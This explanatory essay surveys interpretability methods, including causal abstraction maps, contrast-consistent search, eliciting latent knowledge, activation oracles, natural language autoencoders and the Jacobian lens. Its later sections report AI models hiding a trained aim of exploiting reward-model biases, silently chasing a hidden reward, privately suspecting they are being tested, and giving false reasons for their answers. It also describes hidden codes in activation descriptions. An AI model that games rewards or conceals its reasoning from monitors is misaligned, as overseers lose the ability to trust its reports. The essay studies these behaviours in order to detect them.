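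The researchers then removed the two dimensions that the map had used. If the model needed them to carry, its accuracy should have fallen sharply, but it fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The variable could control the answer, but the model hardly needed it. This isn't conclusive, because models can compensate for a missing part, and a real carry variable might exist in non-linear form. Still, the test gives some evidence of what the model normally relies on, while interchange interventions show only what a change can do to the output.

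### Charging for complexity

Another reply is to allow complex maps but count their complexity against them. Like Aaronson's objection to the factoring rock, this reply is motivated by the idea that a mapping shouldn't do the computing itself. It explains why the eight-layer map for the untrained Pythia model is unconvincing, and why the simpler maps that work after training are better evidence.

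Weighing accuracy against complexity assumes that we can measure complexity and know how much of it a gain in accuracy justifies. For example, we would have to decide whether 95% accuracy with a rotation is better evidence than 100% with a two-layer network. Researchers had the same argument about *probes*, small classifiers that learn to read a variable from a network's internal states. Some compared accuracy and complexity directly, and others preferred the probe that gave the shortest total description of the data. Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never settled.

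The measure also depends on the map's building blocks, so choosing them partly determines which variables look simple. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A map with built-in trigonometric functions can easily read the day from its angle, but a map built only from ReLUs needs more layers.

### Trying the map on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion in a minimal sense. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm if a map lets someone control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. For one fixed network and a fixed list of inputs, they find it hard to see what more anyone could require. But people usually want an explanation that predicts what a system will do in cases they haven't tried, and most of these implementations don't provide one.

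They illustrate the difference with a circuit in which gate D₁ checks whether A₁ = A₂ and gate D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies D₂, and nothing uses D₁. We can still translate this circuit into the three-step algorithm by defining B₁ as D₁ and B₂ as 1 if D₁ = D₂. But the interventions become awkward, because setting B₁ to 0 requires holding D₁ at 0 and also rebuilding D₂ so that it returns 1 when A₃ and A₄ differ.

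Suppose a child has learned to compare shapes in the first pair and faces in the second, and now sees arrows instead of faces. If the child works out each pair separately, they should only need to recognise whether two arrows point the same way. A child who had memorised the answer for each combination of four pictures would have to start again. The three-step algorithm is a good explanation of the child's success if it predicts how the child does with the arrows.

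Sutter, Minder and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the name task. A map that had looked perfect had low accuracy when the test sentences contained none of the names used to train it. New inputs can also provide evidence for a map. Geiger and colleagues cite a study of tasks such as deciding whether a price lies between two numbers, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle variations like a different currency.

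This assumes we know which new inputs belong to the task. The hand-built network passes all 512 tests, but it can disagree with the algorithm if its inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1. For example, if the first pair differs by 1 and the second by 0.004, neither pair matches, so the algorithm outputs 1. The network computes 0.996 − 0.99 × 1.004, which is about 0.002, and outputs 0. Whether this refutes the algorithm depends on whether the task includes fractions. New inputs also have to differ from the training examples in the right way. The parasite features worked on sentences and sums that the researchers had held back for testing, because these were of the same kind as the training examples.

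### Comparing with a control task

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another check for probes. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict both these labels and the real ones. A probe that does equally well on both has probably memorised its answers, so they measured the difference between the two scores. This rules out results that come from the probe's power alone. Other researchers have since applied the method to alignment maps.

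An untrained copy of the model can serve as a control for a map. On the name task, the eight-layer map scores almost 100% on both the trained and untrained models, so the result is not evidence of what the model learned. The gender example suggests another control, testing the map with an algorithm that no competent model would use. If a type of map can make gender control the verb in Pythia-1B, its success with a sensible algorithm is weaker evidence that the model uses that algorithm.

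The difference is meaningful only if the control is about as hard as the real case. Untrained models may not meet this condition. The smallest Pythia models matched the name algorithm better before training than after, possibly because their internal states became more alike late in training and the map could no longer separate them. A small difference can therefore reflect how accessible the information is, and even a difference of zero with this map doesn't show that the algorithm is absent.

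### A mistake or a different algorithm?

Suppose all these checks favour the three-step algorithm, but the network treats a certain smile and a certain frown as the same expression, so its answer is wrong whenever they form the second pair. It seems natural to say that the network is running the algorithm and has misrepresented this pair. We could also write an algorithm whose second step makes an exception for this pair. That algorithm fits the network perfectly, and under it the network is working as described.

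Geiger and colleagues raise this problem because many philosophers think that a state represents something only if it can misrepresent it. To call the answer a mistake, we have to prefer the algorithm that fits less well. They suggest we might do so because the simpler algorithm predicts more cases, or because the larger system treats the answer as an error and corrects itself over time. The second reason depends on training or feedback, which a recording of the network's present activity would not contain.

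They also assume that the inputs and output already have meanings. If A₃ and A₄ stand for facial expressions, then B₂ can mean "these two faces have the same expression". If the same numbers came from two vents in a greenhouse, B₂ would mean that both vents are open or both are closed, and all 512 tests would come out the same.

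## Can statements be read off a network's internal states?

Many researchers want a tool that takes the numbers inside a language model and returns sentences such as "the model thinks the user is testing it". Such a tool would be an interpretation map for internal states, which is more than an algorithm that matches the model's internal activity.

Chalmers calls this aim *propositional interpretability* and argues that finding a model's concepts isn't enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". An interpretability tool also has to identify the model's *attitude* to a statement, such as whether the model believes it, has it as a goal, or only supposes it.

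His long-term goal is *thought logging*, in which a system takes a full record of an AI's computation, plus any relevant facts about its surroundings, and lists the AI's attitudes over time. Chalmers gives a sample log for a chess move. A log for a greenhouse agent might read:

- Goal: the seedlings survive the night.
- Judgement, with probability 0.8: if the heater runs, the seedlings will survive.
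- Goal: the heater runs.
- Action: switch on the heater.

A complete log of a system's attitudes is impossible, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests logging only the active attitudes, or the most significant ones. He expects the work to take decades.

### Probes, features and reasoning text

Probes can already detect some statements. In one study that Chalmers describes, a network learned to play the board game Othello, and researchers trained a probe to tell whether a given square held a black tile. When they changed the network's activity to the pattern for a white tile, it made moves that suited a white tile. But each statement needs its own probe, and training the probe requires examples where someone knows whether the statement is true. A set of probes therefore can't detect a thought that nobody anticipated. Chalmers also sees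 no obvious way to extend probes to goals, since training them would require independent information about what the goals are.

A *sparse autoencoder* learns to rewrite a model's activations (its internal numbers) using a large dictionary of units, only a few of which are active at once, without being given a list of concepts in advance. One autoencoder for the model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, with around 100 active at a time. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, Claude's replies constantly returned to the bridge. But the units mostly provide a list of concepts, without the structure that would join them into statements. Some units may not even stand for concepts. A unit that is active when a model flatters someone may mark a habit, because flattering someone doesn't require thinking about flattery.

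Chalmers mentions one way to recover the missing structure. Researchers trained separate probes for names and countries, and another that detects which name goes with which country. Together, the probes could read off "Greg lives in Italy". The method works only for the kinds of statement its builders prepared for.

Private reasoning text looks most like a thought log, because it already consists of sentences and may mention goals and probabilities. But models sometimes give false reasons for their answers, and the text may leave out important attitudes. It's also no help with a system that doesn't reason in text.

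The conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* raises the more basic objection that there may be no unique log to recover. As in radical interpretation, several incompatible sets of attitudes may satisfy every constraint an interpreter imposes. For the program that heats a greenhouse against frost, for example, a log with a low probability of frost and a large loss predicts the same choices as one with a higher probability and a smaller loss.

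Chalmers's logger may use internal mechanisms as well as choices, so it has more evidence than an observer of behaviour. If the program stores a low probability of frost and multiplies it by a large loss, that is evidence for the first log. In a trained network, though, nobody has labelled the stored numbers.

### Looking for truth without labels

Truth has a property that most concepts lack: if a statement is true, its negation is false. Collin Burns and colleagues used this property in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) to look for what a model takes to be true, without telling the search which statements are true. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), works as follows:

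1. Turn each question into two statements, such as "Do tomatoes need light? Yes" and "Do tomatoes need light? No".
2. Run the model on both and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the search could simply find which word came last.
4. Train a linear probe that turns the activations into two probabilities, p⁺ that the first statement is true and p⁻ that the second is.

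The probe minimises this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) explains that the second term discourages the probe from assigning every statement a probability of 0.5.

| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
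|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepts both statements | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| tomatoes need light | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| tomatoes don't need light | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The last two probes disagree about tomatoes but have the same loss. Swapping true and false replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. At a consistent solution p⁻ = 1 − p⁺, so the swap just exchanges the two numbers. The first term stays at zero, and the smaller number is the same as before. A linear probe can make the swap by reversing the sign of all its weights and its constant. (If the numbers don't add up to 1, the swap can change the loss. For 0.9 and 0.2 it is 0.05, but for 0.1 and 0.8 it is 0.02.)

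A researcher can easily remove this ambiguity with one statement they know to be true, or with statements containing "and". A probe that is the right way round should accept "A and B" only when it accepts both A and B. A reversed probe will accept "A and B" whenever it accepts at least one of them, for the same reason that relabelling the voltages turns an AND gate into an OR gate.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions, and on average CCS was about 4% more accurate than asking the models directly. This shows that the probe often finds something close to the truth, but not that the loss function is the reason it does.

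In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that many other features satisfy the loss equally well. Take any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether they mention a vegetable. A probe could output 1 and 0 for a pair whose question has the feature, and 0 and 1 for any other pair. Its loss would be zero, even though its outputs wouldn't indicate which answers are true. A linear probe can learn such a feature only if the model encodes it in a form the probe can read, but models do this in practice. When they added one of two random words to each question, the probe could learn to detect the word. When they included the opinion of a character called Alice, it could learn Alice's opinion. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that once CCS has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No",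 the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge.

Adding more logical constraints would help rule out the random words, but it would help less with Alice's opinions. If her opinions are consistent, they obey the rules for "not" and "and" just as well as the truth does.

A later method looks for consistent labels instead of a direction in the activations. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues search for a set of labels that avoids logical contradictions and lets the model predict each label well from all the others, then train the model on that set. On tests that included mathematics and common misconceptions, this worked about as well as training on correct labels. But the method finds only concepts that are already prominent in the model. For example, it couldn't discover someone's private preference for poems about the sun. If the model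 knew both the truth and a widespread, consistent error, and the error was more prominent, the method would also have trouble telling them apart.

### A reporter that tells people what they would conclude

Farquhar's probe for Alice's opinion is a small case of a problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in 2021 and called *eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI might know the diamond is gone, and people want it to tell them.

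In a greenhouse example, a network predicts what a camera will show. A second system, the *reporter*, uses the network's internal states to answer the question "Are the plants alive?" People train the reporter on cases they can check. The trained reporter might translate the network's information about the plants into an answer, or it might predict what a person looking at the picture would conclude and give that as its answer.

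| Case | Plants | Camera shows | Translator | Simulator of a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| training | alive | green plants | yes | yes |
| training | dead | brown plants | no | no |
| photograph over the lens | dead | green plants | no | yes |

The two reporters agree on all the training answers, so training can't favour the translator for its accuracy. If cases like the last row are added and the photograph fools the people who write the training answers, they will mark "yes" as correct, and training will penalise the translator for being right.

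Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered other ways to favour the translator, such as penalising complicated or slow reporters, and looked for cases where each would fail. The complexity penalty fails if the network represents the world in terms so different from ours that translating its states is more complicated than simulating a person.

No known method is guaranteed to find the translator, but several approaches might still work. One is to train a probe on easy questions and hope that it carries over to harder ones. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested this with models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes could often find the correct answer anyway, especially in the middle layers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the truthful and untruthful settings, and 75% for questions harder than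 those used to train the probe. These results are encouraging, but the models had learned both answers in human terms, so the test did not cover the worst case for the translator, a network whose knowledge has no simple equivalent in those terms.

A second approach looks for anomalies instead of translating. In the training cases, the network predicts green pixels because the plants are alive. If it predicts green pixels for some other reason, a detector could raise an alarm without any information about photographs. In the experiments with Bob, a detector of this kind distinguished normal from untruthful behaviour with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method needs a good way to measure when the reason has changed, and an alarm doesn't show whether the plants are alive.

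A third approach is to train a model to describe internal states in ordinary language.

### Asking questions about activations

LatentQA, a method developed by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, trains a language model, the decoder, to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers give the other model an instruction, such as to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics, and save activations from the conversation. They then train the decoder on questions about those activations, using the instruction to determine the correct answers.

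Karvonen and colleagues call such decoders *activation oracles*. They found that the oracles answer better if they are first trained on a simpler task, such as reconstructing the text an activation came from. Unlike a probe, an oracle can answer questions it wasn't trained on, but researchers can train it only on activations about which they already know what to ask.

An oracle is itself a language model that knows a lot and tends to give plausible answers. If someone asks it whether the target model thinks the user is Russian, the question already suggests an answer, which the oracle may give without using the activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change the scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked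 one oracle why a model had responded as it did to a request about electronic locks, it gave a made-up, unrelated story about brand names. They trained their oracles on a single narrow set of questions, so better oracles may have these problems less often.

A simple control is to ask the same question about an activation from a different text. If the answer doesn't change, it probably came from the oracle. But a changed answer may still draw on the oracle's own knowledge. Suppose an activation contains only the concept "spider", and the oracle reports that the model is thinking about an animal with eight legs. The answer depends on the activation, but the oracle added the fact that spiders have eight legs.

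### Turning activations into English and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which describes activations without being asked questions about them. It consists of two language models. The *verbaliser* receives one activation and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* tries to recover the activation from that description alone. If h is the activation and ĥ the reconstruction, training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts the NLA with a sparse autoencoder, whose learned units someone has to label afterwards.

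Both parts start as copies of the target model, but a copy writes nonsense when it first receives an activation in place of a word, so the researchers first train both parts on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a text and guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the end of the text, and the verbaliser learns to produce that guess from the activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that the reconstructor can use.

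The score is the *fraction of variance explained*. It is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if it is perfect. The initial training brought the score to about 0.3 or 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions also became more useful for predicting facts about the text and the model's behaviour, though sometimes only slightly. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's result on one classification test rose from 83% to 86%.

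The researchers also used the descriptions to explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English message. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, and even before the word "vodka" in the message. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that its training data paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and later found such data. The verbaliser could have produced "Russian" for reasons unrelated to the model's internal states, but it led the researchers to training data that they could check without it.

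The researchers could also edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changed. In one test, a prompt asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in the prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. Opus usually gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's state. Odd answers were then more common than after a random change of the same kind. This suggests that the model used a state that meant roughly "even numbers earn a reward", not just the separate concepts. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and couldn't be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface. In another test, changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

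### What the reconstruction score leaves open

The verbaliser and reconstructor are in much the same position as the wind gauge and the vent motor, which could succeed with either of two codes. Let V be the verbaliser, R the reconstructor, and π any reversible way of exchanging one description for another. If the verbaliser applies π to its descriptions and the reconstructor undoes it, then

R(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = R(V(h)).

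Ordinary English and a code in which "baking recipe" stands for dogs give the same reconstructions and therefore the same score, so the score alone can't favour English. The initial training on summaries does favour it, together with a penalty that discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment with this kind of code. The researchers began training some NLAs for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on deliberately bad guesses, such as that a baking recipe is about dogs. By the end of training, these NLAs reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary NLAs did, although 99.3% of their statements were still implausible. In ordinary NLAs, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

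Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. But a code in which recipes stand for dogs would probably survive translation, because the French version would still mention a recipe.

The descriptions can contain false details even when they are in ordinary English. As *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out, the reconstruction test doesn't penalise a false addition if the reconstruction stays the same. Similarly, the description "a tall man with a red beard, called Martin" may pick a suspect out of a line-up even if his name is Peter.

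For each of 40 conversations, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared the true description of an activation with eight descriptions of other activations. The true one won all 320 comparisons. Against fluent descriptions in which one, two or four claims had been falsified, it won only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So an NLA can carry plenty of information about an activation without giving a reader much help in deciding whether a particular claim about it is true.

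Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input text, because anyone can verify them. They found that broad themes were right more often than names or quotations. For a text about Korean history, the NLA mentioned a specific historical source that wasn't in it. Claims that recurred at several nearby words were also more often true. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average. None of this directly tests claims about what the model is thinking, which are what people want the NLA for.

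Researchers disagree about whether more training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same. Chen's *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that descriptions became more useful but also contained more unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing's *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that scores on all their tests improved early in training, but that long training could lower scores on some of the tests meant to uncover hidden knowledge or fabrication.

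Chen's remedy is to reward a description in training for making the actual activation probable. Suppose an activation is a single number. One description fits activations that are −1 or 1 with equal probability. Another fits activations that are 0 three quarters of the time and otherwise −2 or 2 with equal probability. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with an average squared error of 1, so the usual reward treats the descriptions alike, whereas Chen's distinguishes them because they give the activation different probabilities. In tests on three families of models, the method kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

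### Whose knowledge is it?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to find out whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. They took the NLA's descriptions at 50 random words of each response and had a grader look for signs of this suspicion. The grader found signs in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never voiced the suspicion. In ordinary coding conversations, it found signs in 2 of 50 responses (4%), both about designing evaluations.

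Nobody can directly check what the model believed, so the researchers changed things that should affect the belief. Rewriting test questions to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged. Adding an activation pattern associated with being tested raised it, and subtracting the pattern lowered it. These results are good evidence that the measure tracks something in the model, but they don't show that a measure of 20% means a 20% belief, and the researchers don't claim that they do. They also don't cleanly separate the belief "this is a test" from a mere association with tests, since either could produce the same phrases.

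A harder case is an audit of a model with a hidden aim. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of *reward models*, the systems that score answers during training. They then taught the model to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor with an NLA could identify this aim without seeing any of the training data, and the NLA's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study.

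But the verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so it had the same knowledge of the study in its own weights. It could have mentioned the study because the activation contained it, or because something in the activation triggered the verbaliser's own knowledge. Some evidence supports the first explanation. NLAs for a later layer, two thirds of the way through the model, mentioned individual biases but not reward models. If the mentions came only from the verbaliser's own knowledge, the choice of layer would probably matter less. Either source is useful to an auditor who only wants to know what the altered model has learned, but the difference matters for a thought log, because an entry is supposed to record what the model was thinking at that moment.

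A stronger test would start the verbaliser from a model that had never been trained on the study and compare the results. If it still described an invented study of reward models, the information must have come from the activation. Failure to do so would be weaker evidence that the activation lacked the information, because the verbaliser might simply be unable to put it into words.

### Words that a model is ready to say

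In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which uses a much simpler decoder. Their *Jacobian lens* involves no training. For each layer, they measure how a small change in an activation would change the model's final layer, both at the current word and at later ones. They average the results over many positions in 1,000 texts to get a matrix J. For an activation h, the lens then computes

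softmax(W norm(Jh)),

where norm rescales the numbers and W is the matrix that the model itself uses to score its next token. The result is a ranking of tokens that the activation tends, on average, to make the model produce sooner or later.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. On 50 questions that need an unstated step like this, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new word 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

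A fixed matrix can't reason from "spider" to "eight" as an oracle might. But the "spider" direction could still contain some of the answer, so swapping it may also have swapped 8 for 6. To check this, the researchers swapped the intermediate concept and the answer at different depths. Swapping the concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests the model uses "spider" before it has worked out the number.

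They also asked whether the lens finds a special part of a concept's representation or just one part among many. They measured the representation without the lens, then separated the part made up of a few lens directions from the rest. In one test, the model named an item it had chosen from a category such as sports. In the other, it answered questions that depended on an unstated step.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five answers | Unstated step: answer changed to match |
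|---|---|---|
| lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| part of the representation in lens directions | 59% | 61% |
| the rest of the representation | 5% | 28% |

In the first test, the part of the representation in lens directions had most of the effect, though it contained only 6% to 7% of the variance. In the second test, the success rate for the rest of the representation fell from 28% to 6% when the researchers stopped it from acting through lens directions later on. So the lens captures only a small part of a model's activity, but that part strongly affects what the model reports.

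For a thought log, the lens's main limitation is the one Chalmers raised about concepts: it can show "spider", "legs" and "eight", but not how they fit together. It also works with single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection". An active concept also doesn't reveal the model's attitude. When the researchers told models to ignore a topic while copying a sentence, the topic appeared in the lens less often than when they told the models to think about it, but more often than when they gave no instruction.

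An intervention can sometimes show what attitude a model takes toward the content of an internal state. In one game, a model had to repeat its last choice if the result had made it happy and switch if it had made it sad. The prompt mentioned both strategies, but the lens showed mainly the appropriate one, and replacing "repeat" with "switch" in the internal state reversed the model's choice. This effect makes it reasonable to read the state as a plan. The word "switch" alone would not be enough evidence, since it could equally well be part of a description of what someone else did.

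Interventions can also show that a single entry in a thought log would be misleading. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and "Victor Hugo" when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Neither "the passage is in French" nor "the passage is in Spanish" would therefore be a log entry that predicts both the model's answers and its continuation.
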